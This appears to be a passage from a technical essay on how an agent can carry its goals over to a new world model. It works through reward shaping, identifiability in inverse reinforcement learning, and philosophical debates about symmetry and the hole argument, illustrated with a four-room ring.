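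The meta-preference for symmetry doesn't help on the ring. The old and new rings both have four rooms, so each old room corresponds to exactly one new room. Once the agent has chosen φ, the constraint fixes the utility of every new room, and the prior has no effect. The prior can't help to choose φ either, because the four rival utility functions are rotations of one another, and a prior that ignores the names of the rooms must give all four the same score. If we relax the constraint so that the prior has some influence, the meta-preference pushes the agent towards a constant utility function, which gives it no reason to prefer any room over another.

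The proposal works better when a symmetry concerns only details that the old model lacked. Suppose each room in the old model turns out to contain two alcoves, and a symmetry swaps the alcoves within each room. The constraint fixes the average value of each pair but not the value of each alcove. Invariance under the swap makes the two alcoves equally good, which is a sensible default because the old goal gave no reason to prefer either. It is therefore reasonable to use a preference for invariance to extend a goal to new distinctions, but not to erase distinctions that the goal already makes.

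### Potential shaping

Some failures of the test have no effect on what the agent does. The best-known cause is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to give a learning agent extra guidance. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* to

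R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

For each step of delay, the agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. When we add up the rewards along a history, the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it. After T steps the total has changed by γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). The first term approaches zero as T grows if Φ is bounded, and the second depends only on the starting state. The total therefore changes by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy is still the best.

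We can check this on the ring. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent receive a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and 0 for each anticlockwise step. Always going clockwise is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from any room. Now add shaping with a potential of 5 in room 0 and 0 elsewhere. Entering room 0 now adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. The value of room 0 falls to 5, and the other rooms are still worth 10. Each entry in the table is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next room.

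| Room | Step clockwise | Step anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 + 9 = 5 | −5 + 9 = 4 |
| 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 |
| 2 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 3 | 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

Clockwise is still better by exactly 1 in every room, but the shaped reward fails the invariance test badly. The four clockwise steps form one orbit, and their rewards range from −4 to 5.5. Rewards overall range from −5 to 5.5, so the gap is 9.5/10.5, or about 90%, even though the difference never affects a decision.

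Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why comparing rewards directly misleads. Doubling a reward function many times moves it far from the original without changing any preference, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. They therefore standardise rewards before comparing them. One of their methods fixes a policy and computes the value of each state under it. It then adjusts the reward for each step by subtracting the value of the state the agent leaves and adding γ times the value of the state it enters. With the policy "always clockwise", every clockwise step on the ring then has a reward of 0 and every anticlockwise step has −1, with or without the shaping, so the gap disappears. They then divide the result by its overall size to remove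 differences of scale. To use this method in the invariance test, we need a policy that itself respects the symmetry, as "always clockwise" does.

Shaping can also be recognised directly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards must add up to zero around any loop. Otherwise an agent can profit by repeating the loop. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and rode in circles because its extra reward did not come from a potential.

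For discounted rewards, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, check whether an added reward has the same total on pairs of two-step routes that start and end in the same places. From room 1 to room 3, the shaping above adds 4.5 and then −5 × 0.9 through room 0, for a total of zero, and it also adds zero through room 2. A reward of 1 for entering room 0 fails this check because one route gives 1 and the other gives nothing. Jenner and colleagues prove that on graphs such as the ring, where any two steps from one state can lead on to a common state, an added reward that passes the check for every such pair is pure shaping. They also liken shaping to the gauge transformations of physics.

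### What behaviour reveals about a reward

An agent may learn its goal from human behaviour instead of receiving it from a programmer. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from the actions of someone pursuing it. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the learning algorithm must select one. If that function fails the invariance test, the failure may come from the algorithm rather than the person.

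*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function in a single environment. It assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that can never happen |
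| Noisy choices between complete histories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for steps that no history reaches |
| Choices between gambles over complete histories | The same, and multiplication by a positive number |
| The policy of an expert who makes random mistakes, but fewer costly ones | Any shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward |
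| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

If people are more likely to make a mistake when two options are close in value, we can infer how far apart the options are from how often people choose the wrong one. If a person never made mistakes, their choices would show only which option was better.

Skalse and Abate later showed that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, moving reward between an action's possible results, and positive scaling. Data from the error-prone expert are therefore enough to recover the whole ranking, whereas data from a perfect expert are enough to recover only the best policies, except in environments with one state and two actions.

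These guarantees hold only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probable results of some actions change, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give those actions any expected reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on the result of an action as well as on the action itself. The same problem can arise when an agent's new world model predicts different results for its actions, even if the translation is otherwise perfect.

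More recent work reduces the ambiguity by using several environments. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity. They find that demonstrations narrow down the reward most when the learner can ask only a few questions, and comparisons do so when data are unlimited. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in as few as two environments can suffice if their dynamics differ enough. Their method chooses the environments in which to watch the expert, and in their experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

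The ring shows why changing the dynamics helps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition under which behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition fails if some non-constant potential produces a shaping term that depends only on the state the agent is leaving. On the ring, a potential with one value in rooms 0 and 2 and another in rooms 1 and 3 does this, because both actions always move the agent between an even room and an odd one. A reward for each step in room 0 or room 2 fails the invariance test and has two rival translations, but both allow exactly the same behaviour because the agent spends every second step in an even room whatever it does. If the agent could also stay put, the condition would hold and the reward would affect its behaviour.

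Extra environments can't resolve an ambiguity that comes from a symmetry they all share. The results above assume that the learner can see the expert's state. If the records instead show only the expert's actions and the identical views of the unlit rooms, and the expert starts in a random room, then an expert who heads for room 0 produces the same records, on average, as one who heads for room 1. This is true in every environment with the same rotations.

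### Diagnosing a failure

Suppose a utility function on the ring still favours room 0 after we have removed any shaping. This has three possible explanations, which call for different responses.

The gap may be a specification error. Perhaps a programmer meant to value all four rooms equally but filled in only the first entry of a table, and the software read the blanks as zeros. One sign of such an error is that the person who set the goal says they value two states in the same orbit equally. If the agent learned the goal, another sign is that the gap moves to a different room when training uses different random starting values. Averaging over the group is the right repair for this error because it removes only unintended differences.

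The model may also leave out an anchor. For example, the person may want the agent in room 0 because the charger is there, but the model contains no charger. Learned rewards are prone to this problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that when a model omits part of the state, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and the constraints on them. The sign of a missing anchor is that the preference follows something the model omits. If the charger moved to room 2, the person would want the agent in room 2.

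To test for this, we should add the charger to the model and let it be in any room. The model then has sixteen states, and its rotations move the agent and the charger together. "Be where the charger is" passes the invariance test, while "be in room 0 wherever the charger is" still fails. Adding a charger that is always in room 0 would not be enough because, like the light in room 0, it would break every symmetry, so even goals unrelated to the charger would pass.

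Finally, the person may really care about a distinction that the model treats as empty. The sign is that they would still give something up to get one state rather than the other, even though they know that nothing in the model distinguishes the two and cannot name anything missing from it. Such cases are easy to confuse with missing anchors. For example, someone may want their own wedding ring back, and not an exact replica, because only theirs was at the wedding. A model that recorded the past would include that fact. If the preference remains when no such fact exists, averaging would delete it. Whether anything of value would be lost depends on whether the symmetry connects two different situations or two descriptions of the same one.

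## Deciding whether a symmetry changes anything: the whole world or a part of it

A symmetry can make a situation better or worse only if it leads to a different situation, rather than redescribing the same one. The same transformation may do either, depending on whether it acts on the whole modelled world (a global transformation) or on one part while leaving the rest unchanged (a subsystem transformation).

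### Galileo's ship

In 1632 Galileo asked his readers to imagine shutting themselves in a cabin below deck on a large ship. As long as the ship moves smoothly at a constant speed, every experiment in the cabin gives the same result as it would if the ship were standing still. Someone on the shore can easily tell whether the ship is moving.

If we boost the ship by 5 metres per second, its speed relative to the shore rises from 0 to 5, but nothing inside the cabin behaves differently. If we boost everything by the same amount, including the shore, the relative speed stays at 0 and no measurement could detect the boost. According to *When scale is surplus* (2021), boosting only the ship leaves the ship and the shore each unchanged but changes their relative velocity.

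In *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, Greaves and Wallace (2011) distinguish two kinds of symmetry. A theoretical symmetry connects two mathematical descriptions of the same state of affairs, as a boost of the whole universe does. An empirical symmetry connects two different states of affairs that no measurement inside some subsystem can tell apart, as a boost of the ship does. Greaves and Wallace assume without argument that a boost of the whole universe is only a redescription. Most physicists and philosophers of physics agree, but not all do. Greaves and Wallace note that those who disagree can read "the same" as "experimentally indistinguishable".

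A globe illustrates the same contrast. Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, points out that rotating the continents on a mathematical sphere does not produce a new geography, because it changes only the labels of the points. But turning a real globe under a desk lamp changes which country is lit.

### Direct empirical significance

Philosophers say that a symmetry has direct empirical significance if we can observe it in the way that we can observe the symmetry of Galileo's ship. Brading and Brown (2004), in *Are Gauge Symmetry Transformations Observable?*, build on work by the philosopher Kosso (2000) and set two conditions:

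- Transforming a subsystem relative to some reference system must produce a situation that we can tell apart from the original.
- The transformed subsystem must behave internally just as the original did.

A transformation of the whole universe fails the first condition because it leaves no reference system. It can still have indirect significance. For example, Noether's theorem links many symmetries of the laws to conserved quantities such as energy.

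The debate is about which symmetries meet both conditions. Its participants use "global" for a transformation that is the same at every point of space and time, and "local" for one that can vary from point to point. This has nothing to do with whether the transformation acts on the whole world, so "uniform" and "varying" are clearer names. A boost is uniform. The gauge symmetry of electromagnetism is varying. In one version of the theory, a matter field ψ gives each point a complex number, which has a size and a phase. The phase is an angle that shows how far a wave has got through its cycle. There is also an electromagnetic potential A. For any smooth function χ of space and time, the equations still hold if we replace

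ψ with e^(iqχ)ψ, and A with A + ∂χ,

where q is the charge and ∂χ is the rate at which χ changes from point to point.

Brading and Brown argue that only uniform symmetries of space and time, such as boosts and rotations, have direct significance. Kosso had also included uniform changes of phase. His evidence was that delaying both halves of a split electron beam equally leaves the experimental result unchanged. Brading and Brown reply that this example fails the first condition, because we have no evidence that the delay changed the physical state.

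Greaves and Wallace object to using the distinction between uniform and varying symmetries to decide which symmetries have observable consequences. A uniform transformation is a special case of a varying one, in which χ is constant. It would be strange if a symmetry had observable consequences in a simple theory and lost them when physicists adopted a more accurate theory with a larger group of symmetries.

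Their alternative starts from the boundary between a subsystem and its environment. Write *s* for the state of the subsystem, *e* for the state of the environment, and *s*∗*e* for the state of the world that they form together. Not every pair fits together. The two parts of a field, for example, have to agree where they meet. Now apply a symmetry σ to the subsystem and leave the environment alone. There are three possibilities:

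- σ(*s*)∗*e* always exists and describes the same world as *s*∗*e*. Greaves and Wallace call such a symmetry "interior". An example is a gauge transformation that fades to nothing before it reaches the boundary. It has no direct significance.
- σ is not interior, but σ(*s*) still fits the old environment when the subsystem is isolated. The result is in general a different world. Neither part has changed internally, so the difference lies entirely in the relation between them.
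- σ(*s*) no longer fits the old environment. We can still realise the symmetry by finding a different environment that fits.

The table gives their examples of the last two.

| Example | What changes in the description of the subsystem | Does it fit the old environment? | What is physically different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's ship | Its velocity | Yes | Its motion relative to the shore |
| 't Hooft's beam splitter | The phase of half a beam | Yes | Its phase relative to the other half |
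| Faraday's cage | The electric potential inside a metal cage | No | The charge on the outside |
| Einstein's elevator | The acceleration of everything inside | No | The gravitational field around it |

Faraday took candles and electrometers into a charged metal cube and could not detect the charge. In Einstein's elevator thought experiment, a freely falling laboratory behaves like one floating in empty space. In both cases, measuring the environment alone would reveal a difference. With Galileo's ship, only a measurement involving both the ship and its environment can reveal one.

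### 't Hooft's beam splitter

The physicist Gerard 't Hooft described the disputed gauge example in 1980. A device splits a beam of electrons into two halves, which take separate paths to a screen. If the halves are equally strong, the brightness at each point of the screen is proportional to 1 + cos δ, where δ is the difference between their phases at that point. This produces bright and dark stripes. Delaying both halves equally does not change δ, so the stripes stay where they are. Delaying only the upper half by 180 degrees makes the brightness proportional to 1 − cos δ, so the bright and dark stripes swap places.

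Greaves and Wallace treat the upper half as the ship and the lower half as the shore. No measurement of the upper half alone can detect the delay, but comparing the two halves can. Critics have raised several objections.

**The delay is not a gauge transformation.** Brading and Brown point out that a gauge transformation multiplies the whole field at a point by the same phase factor, so it cannot alter δ at the screen, where both halves are present. If we transform only the region around the upper half, either the potential jumps at the edge of the region, or the change is smooth and amounts to a gauge transformation of everything, which nobody could observe. Greaves and Wallace answer that this overlooks the gap between the beams, where the matter field is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any phase factor. We can therefore give each half a different constant phase without a jump in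 the field, and constant phases do not alter the potential. The change is a gauge transformation of each half, but not of the two together.

Brading and Brown object that half a beam is not a subsystem, because the experiment works even with one electron at a time, and there is then only one system. Greaves and Wallace reply that the same equations could describe a classical field, whose halves would be ordinary separate things. They also think we should use the word "subsystem" in whatever way makes the physics clearest.

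**The environment changes too.** Friederich raises this objection in *Symmetry, empirical equivalence, and identity*. The screen is part of the environment, and its pattern is different. But that difference is a later effect of the changed relation. Similarly, a boosted ship may hit rocks that it would otherwise have missed, and we don't conclude from the damage to the rocks that the boost was really a change to the shore.

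**The phase of the upper half is arbitrary.** Friederich considers this reply and shows that either phase of the upper half can describe either pattern, but only if he adjusts the field and the potential where the beams overlap. Greaves and Wallace hold the environment fixed when they compare two phases, whereas Friederich also redescribes part of the environment. His argument therefore shows that the phase of the upper half means nothing on its own, but the phase difference where the beams meet is the same in all his descriptions of a given pattern.

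### Friederich's objection to varying symmetries

Friederich also has a general proof that varying symmetries never have direct significance. It rests on four assumptions:

1. A symmetry of a part has direct significance only if it turns some state of that part into a physically different one.
2. Two states of a part are physically the same if exchanging them never makes a difference to the whole world.
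3. If two neighbouring parts are jointly in the same physical state as before, each of them is in the same state as before.
4. Any varying symmetry of a part can be extended into its surroundings so that it fades out and becomes interior to a larger region.

Any varying symmetry of a part can be extended into a larger region until it fades out. The larger region is then in the same physical state as before, so the third assumption implies that the original part is too. The first assumption then implies that the symmetry has no direct significance.

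Friederich calls the third assumption "modest anti-holism". He defends it with the example of two identical spheres that swap states. If someone outside is pointing at one of them, the swap makes a difference, even though it may seem to change nothing. He thinks the assumption is hard to deny because it applies only when no possible environment would reveal a change.

Murgueitio Ramírez, in *A puzzle concerning local symmetries and their empirical significance*, rejects Friederich's conclusion. In a universe of two objects, boosting one makes a difference if the other stays as it was, but not if the other receives the same boost. Whether a transformation makes a difference therefore depends on what happens to the surroundings. Friederich's proof transforms the surroundings to match the part, finds no difference, and concludes that there would be none if the surroundings had stayed the same.

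The assumption also conflicts with Teh's analysis in *Galileo's Gauge* (2016). As Murgueitio Ramírez explains it, Teh separates "small" gauge transformations, which we can smoothly deform to the identity far from the subsystem, from "large" ones, which we cannot. Only the large ones can have direct significance. Friederich's assumption would let us go from the fact that small transformations lack direct significance to the conclusion that large ones lack it too.

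Friederich accepts that one can consistently reject his assumptions. He also accepts that, surprisingly, they imply that even a boost of Galileo's ship has no direct significance in general relativity, where the symmetries of space and time are varying. He sees this as an improvement, because the cabin at rest and the cabin in motion are then a single state that can be related to the shore in different ways. On this reading, much of the dispute is about whether a subsystem's state includes its relation to its surroundings.

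### Joining regions together

Gomes (2019), in *Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries*, asks whether the internal states of two isolated regions determine the state of the whole. Sometimes they don't, because the same two internal states can fit together in more than one way. He identifies direct significance with this failure. Gauge symmetries can have direct significance, but only a finite set of them and only under special conditions.

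This also suggests why physicists keep variables that seem redundant. One answer in *Why gauge?* (Gomes 2021) is that we need them to couple subsystems. The phase of half a beam is useless for describing that half alone, but we need it to calculate what happens when the halves meet. Gomes later argued that symmetry becomes relevant again when regions are joined, even in theories where physicists can normally ignore it.

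Wallace developed the framework further in 2019 work on isolated systems, but he had to restrict some of it to "generic" states. Gomes aims to remove this restriction in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries* (2021). Exceptional states can cause trouble because a symmetry may leave them unchanged, just as turning a perfectly plain ball, unlike a marked one, doesn't change its relation to the table.

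An agent can usually translate its goals without taking a side in this debate. Both sides agree that the stripes move when we delay half the beam, and that delaying everything equally changes nothing. A goal about the stripes therefore has no rival translations, but a goal that the upper half should have a phase of exactly 90 degrees does.

### A ring with a box

To apply this to values, suppose that the unlit four-room ring also contains a box. The agent can step one room in either direction and can take the box along if they are in the same room. It can also sense whether the box is in its room. In state (*a*, *b*), the agent is in room *a* and the box is in room *b*. There are 16 joint states, as with the charger in the previous section.

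The global transformations rotate the agent and the box together, from (*a*, *b*) to (*a* + *k*, *b* + *k*), counting around the ring. These four rotations are the only symmetries if actions and sensor signals keep their names. (If the box could never move, the states would fall into four separate sets, one for each box position, and there would be 24 symmetries because the sets could be shuffled.) A joint rotation never changes the displacement *b* − *a*, the number of clockwise steps from the agent to the box, so the states form four orbits, one for each displacement.

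| Displacement | Where the box is | States in the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the agent's room | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) |
| 1 | One room clockwise | (0,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,0) |
| 2 | Opposite | (0,2), (1,3), (2,0), (3,1) |
| 3 | One room anticlockwise | (0,3), (1,0), (2,1), (3,2) |

An invariant utility function must give every state in a row the same value, so it consists of four numbers, one for each displacement. "Be where the box is" gives 1 to the top row and 0 to the others, so it has only one translation. "Be in room 0" gives different values to states in the same row and still has four translations.

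Rotating the agent by one room while leaving the box in place changes the relation between them. If both began in room 0, the state changes from (0,0) to (1,0), and the utility of "be where the box is" correctly falls from 1 to 0 because the agent has left the box. The rotation would be a symmetry of the ring if the box were not there, just as a boost is a symmetry of the cabin considered alone. Since all the rooms are alike, the agent and the box each have only one internal state, but there are four ways to combine them.

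A utility function should therefore be insensitive to global transformations, but it may be sensitive to subsystem transformations. Rotating the agent and the box separately can turn any of the 16 states into any other, so a utility function that also ignored those rotations would assign every state the same utility.

The ring also gives a counterexample to modest anti-holism. In a world that contains only the ring, the agent and the box, rotating the agent and the box together makes no difference, although rotating either one alone does. If we add a fixed lamp, the same joint rotation does make a difference, because it changes where the agent and the box are relative to the lamp. The lamp has the same role as the pointing finger in Friederich's example.

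### Restating a goal as a relation

An agent can sometimes fix a goal that fails the test by restating it in terms of relations. Suppose a programmer wrote "be in room 0" when the box was in room 2 and a movable lamp was in room 3. "Be opposite the box" and "be one room clockwise of the lamp" both pick out room 0, and both are invariant when the model includes the lamp. But if the box moves to room 3, the first goal picks out room 1, while the second still picks out room 0.

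The right restatement depends on why the programmer chose room 0, so we can't identify it by symmetry. If the box is hot and the agent should stay as far from it as possible, the first restatement is better. If nobody knows the reason, the agent should treat the two restatements as different candidate goals, even though each would survive translation on its own.

### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the model contains everything the preference refers to. Suppose a robot's model covers only the cabin of Galileo's ship, and its goal is to travel towards a port at 5 metres per second. In this model a boost is a global transformation, so under the rule the robot would have to stop caring about its velocity. If we add the port to the model, the same boost becomes a subsystem transformation. The goal is then about velocity relative to the port, and the rule allows the robot to keep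 it.

A model can predict well and still leave out the interactions that determine whether a symmetry changes anything. Greaves and Wallace remark that Galileo's cabin would no longer count as isolated if it contained a GPS tracker. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) points out that small interactions between the ship's contents and the shore have no noticeable effect on the ship's motion, but undermine the justification for treating a boost as a redescription. A modeller who only wanted to predict events in the cabin would reasonably leave such interactions out. The same caution applies to reflections, since a mirror-image organism may be unable to live on ordinary food even if it could live on mirror-image food.

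As with the missing charger, the agent should therefore add whatever the goal might refer to, such as objects outside the modelled region or things it expects to meet later, and run the test again. If the preference still distinguishes states that a global transformation connects, then under the rule the agent should ignore the distinction. This rule depends on the assumption that symmetric descriptions of a whole world describe the same world.

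## What the hole argument shows about goals tied to bare points or labels

The hole argument is the best-known argument for treating symmetric descriptions of a whole world as descriptions of the same world. It comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, whose symmetries are far more flexible than those of the ring. Rotating the ring moves every room by the same amount at every moment, but a symmetry of general relativity can leave everything up to now unchanged and rearrange only what comes later. This is a problem for any goal that refers to a point of space and time without describing it.

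### Models of general relativity

A model of general relativity has three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999) explains for beginners:

- The manifold M is a set of events, each of which is a place at an instant. Four numbers are enough to label the events in any small region smoothly. The manifold alone has no distances or durations, and does not determine which events come before others.
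- The metric *g* is a field that gives the distance or the elapsed time between neighbouring events, and so along any path. Gravity is the curvature of the metric.
- The matter fields T represent stars, light and everything else. The history of a galaxy is a line through the manifold.

A diffeomorphism is a one-to-one map *d* from the manifold to itself that is smooth in both directions. *The Hole Argument* (Pooley 2020) uses it to define a moved field *d*\*F, which has at each event *p* the value that F had at *d*(*p*). If we move every field this way, the new model (M, *d*\**g*, *d*\*T) satisfies Einstein's equations whenever the old one does. This property is called general covariance.

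No observation can distinguish the two models, because everything we can measure is the same in both, such as the time a clock records on a journey or the number of particles in a galaxy. If a galaxy stays midway between two others in the original model, it may seem to swerve towards one of them in a diagram of the new model. But the metric has moved too, so the galaxy is still midway and has not accelerated.

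### Earman and Norton's argument

John Earman and John Norton published the modern version of the argument in 1987. Their target was substantivalism, the view that spacetime exists in its own right and is more than a set of relations between material things. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a solution of Einstein's equations and pick an instant. Choose a region that lies entirely after that instant, and call it the hole.
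2. Choose a diffeomorphism that leaves every event outside the hole where it is, but moves some events inside it.
3. Move all the fields with this diffeomorphism. The result is another solution, and it has the same field values as the first at every event outside the hole.
4. Inside the hole, the two solutions disagree about which events have which values. A galaxy that passes through event E in one may miss E in the other.
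5. Substantivalists think that events are real things, so they must count these as two different possible worlds.
6. The laws and the complete state of the world outside the hole are compatible with both. General relativity is therefore indeterministic.

The hole can be as small as we like, so this indeterminism affects every region of every spacetime. Earman and Norton accept that determinism might be false, but think that "if it fails it should fail for a reason of physics". Here it fails only because of a philosophical view about events. They also object that no observation could reveal which of the two worlds is ours.

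Both problems disappear if we accept Leibniz equivalence, the thesis that models connected by a diffeomorphism represent the same physical situation. The name comes from Leibniz's argument against Clarke, Newton's spokesman, that swapping east and west throughout the universe would change nothing.

Pooley restates the assumptions so that they are mainly about possible worlds, with models as a way of representing them:

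- **Plurality:** substantivalists must accept that several possible worlds have the same pattern of fields and differ only in which events have which place in it.
- **Models:** if one model represents one of these worlds, the other can represent a different one.
- **Copossible:** if the theory allows one of the worlds, it allows the other.

### Einstein's version and his reply

Einstein devised the argument in 1913 for a different purpose, to try to prove that no generally covariant theory of gravity could work. He had already considered generally covariant equations very close to those he later adopted, but rejected them because he could not see how they would reduce to Newton's theory when gravity is weak. His hole was a region empty of matter, and he asked whether the matter and metric outside it would determine the metric inside. They would not, and he concluded that every generally covariant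 theory violates the law of causality. The mathematician David Hilbert believed the same for a time.

Einstein returned to generally covariant equations late in 1915 and published his answer to the hole argument in 1916. He argued that the physical content of a theory consists entirely of coincidences, such as the meeting of two particles. A diffeomorphism moves the paths of both particles together, so if they met before, they still meet. Two models related by a diffeomorphism share all their coincidences, so they describe the same situation.

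### Answers about the nature of spacetime

Relationalists reject both substantivalism and Plurality. They hold that events do not exist independently of matter and fields, so worlds cannot differ only in which event is where.

Sophisticated substantivalists also deny Plurality, but they still believe that events are real. They hold that only its place in the pattern of fields makes an event in one possible world the same as an event in another. This view, which rejects haecceitism for events, is currently popular. Critics such as Dasgupta reply that nobody has properly explained how events can be real without further facts about which is which. In *Same-diff?*, Gomes (2022) acknowledges the related difficulty that the pattern cannot single out an event if the world is too uniform.

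Tim Maudlin accepts that the two models describe different ways for the world to be, but denies Copossible. According to his metric essentialism, an event could not have had different geometrical properties and still been the same event. So if one model represents a possible world, the other represents an impossible one. The drawback is that we can no longer say, in the ordinary sense, that spacetime would have been more curved here if there had been more mass nearby. Maudlin has to say instead that there would have been a different spacetime, with different points.

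One can also accept the indeterminism and argue that it is harmless. Pooley distinguishes two definitions of determinism. Under the stricter one, worlds with exactly the same past must have exactly the same future. Under the qualitative one, worlds with the same pattern of properties in the past must have the same pattern in the future, whichever individuals have the properties. The hole argument is a problem only for the stricter kind.

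The qualitative definition is too lenient. For example, a particle of type A might sit exactly halfway between two particles of type B, under laws that require it to move towards one of them at a certain time but do not determine which. Both outcomes have the same overall pattern, so the definition counts these laws as deterministic. Melia repairs the definition by requiring that the past also determine what happens to each part of the world. Before the move, the two pairs consisting of A and one B fit exactly the same description, yet one pair will get closer together and the other won't, so the laws fail the repaired test. The two hole models pass it because the diffeomorphism that leaves their shared past unchanged also matches up their futures, part by part.

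### Does the argument misuse mathematics?

Weatherall (2014), in *Regarding the "Hole Argument"*, claims that the argument rests on confusing two ways of comparing models. He illustrates this with the integers and a new kind of addition, in which the sum of *n* and *m* is *n* + *m* − 1. The zero is now 1, because adding 1 to any number leaves that number unchanged. The old and new systems contain the same numbers and have the same structure, but differ in which number is the zero. Nobody would conclude from this that it is unclear which integer is zero. Matching each *n* in the old system with *n* + 1 in the new one preserves the structure and pairs the old zero with the new zero. The systems differ only when we match each number with itself, which does not preserve their structure.

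Weatherall thinks the same is true of the hole argument, and says that "one cannot have it both ways". If we match events using the diffeomorphism, the two models have the same metric everywhere. If we match each event with itself, their metrics differ, but we lose our reason for calling the models equivalent.

Pooley and Read (2021), in *On the Mathematics and Metaphysics of the Hole Argument*, reply that the argument for indeterminism matches each event with itself throughout, so it never switches between the two comparisons. Outside the hole, the diffeomorphism also maps each event to itself, so the models agree there on either comparison. Inside the hole, the models disagree about which event has which properties when each event is matched with itself, and this disagreement is enough for the argument.

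They have more sympathy for a version of Weatherall's point about observation. An observer must arbitrarily choose which model represents her world before *p* refers to anything. She then knows that the other models represent alternatives to it. Similarly, someone who says "my desk is here" doesn't have to wonder whether the desk is really three metres to the north.

Pooley adds that Plurality did not come from the mathematics. If there really are worlds that differ only in which event is which, and general relativity cannot distinguish them, then the theory allows all of them and is therefore indeterministic. This seems right. *Disregarding the 'Hole Argument'* (2014) similarly argues that physical equivalence depends on what we think about the world and how we use the mathematics.

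In 2021 Halvorson and Manchak tried to close a gap in Weatherall's argument. An isometry is a map between spacetimes that preserves the metric, and they used a theorem that what it does in any open region determines what it does everywhere. Only one isometry between the two models therefore leaves everything outside the hole in place, and it makes them agree inside as well. *The Hole Argument and Beyond, Part I* (2023) objects that mathematicians often, but not always, ignore the identity of the objects in a structure. The theorem shows that there is only one correct way to match the two patterns of fields, but not that a world consists of nothing but its pattern, so a substantivalist can still accept Plurality.

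The debate has since moved to what counts as an isomorphism. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), in *Deterministic Theories*, discuss an example of Belot's in which the same equations seem to belong to two theories. In the first, the equations govern the electromagnetic potentials, and models that differ by a gauge transformation count as isomorphic, so the theory is deterministic. In the second, space is full of tiny particles called "blips", and the same variables represent their charges and velocities. A gauge transformation now changes how the blips move, and the equations do not determine their future motion. Belot concluded that determinism depends on how we interpret a theory. Halvorson and colleagues reply that the two theories differ mathematically because they have different isomorphisms.

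Bradley and Weatherall's *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025) extends this approach. Philosophers usually distinguish between removing surplus structure from a theory and keeping it while counting symmetric models as the same possibility. Bradley and Weatherall argue that this distinction does not matter for theories like general relativity, whose symmetric models are already isomorphic. They also think that whether a symmetry is a sign of trouble depends on what we want the theory to express. Gomes lists their paper and March and Read's *What is this sophistication thing anyway?* (2025) among the main works on this dispute.

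### Why an agent cannot plan for a bare event

The following consequence for goals is an inference from the hole argument, and not a published result.

Suppose an agent can program a lamp to shine tomorrow for either one hour or ten. The agent's utility is 1 if the lamp is lit at *p* and 0 otherwise, where *p* is an event in tomorrow's part of the manifold, identified only by its label. The agent knows the laws and the complete state of the world outside a hole that contains *p*. It works out a solution for the one-hour program, in which some events in the hole are lit and others are dark.

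Every diffeomorphism *d* that moves only events in the hole gives another solution with the same data outside the hole. In that solution, the lamp's state at *p* is its state at *d*(*p*) in the original. If the hole is a single connected region, we can choose *d* so that *d*(*p*) is any event in it, lit or dark. The one-hour program is therefore compatible with a utility of either 1 or 0. So is the ten-hour program, provided the hole still contains dark events when that program runs. The agent therefore has no reason to choose one program over the other.

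Probabilities don't help, because the laws don't assign any to the different solutions. On the ring, the agent could give the four rotations equal weight, but there is no uniform probability distribution over all diffeomorphisms.

Choosing an anchor in the present does not help in general relativity either, although it does on the ring. If an agent on the ring declares that its current room is room 0, its actions then determine the number of every room it enters. In general relativity, the agent can declare that a certain event is where it is now, like Pooley and Read's observer. But the diffeomorphism leaves the present unchanged, so this declaration does not settle which event tomorrow is *p*.

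Goals about labels fail in the same way. An agent that wants to be at certain coordinates tomorrow cannot act on that goal if nothing physical determines how the coordinates continue into the future. Another agent might want the electromagnetic potential in a laboratory to be zero at noon tomorrow. A gauge transformation that does nothing until this evening can change that potential without changing any electric or magnetic field.

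### Goals about relations between fields

Suppose instead that the goal is for the lamp to be lit when the agent's clock reads noon. In the original solution, the clock reads noon at some event *q*, and the lamp is lit there. In the new solution, the clock reads noon at *d*⁻¹(*q*), the event that *d* sends to *q*. The lamp has moved in the same way, so it is lit there too. The utility is 1 in both solutions, and the agent can compare its two programs.

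This solution works only if the laws determine the pattern of fields, but they don't have to determine which events have which place in it. Weatherall notes that the laws determine the pattern in many cases of interest, but not in every spacetime. The agent doesn't have to settle the debate about substantivalism, because a goal about a bare event fails on all of the main views, for different reasons.

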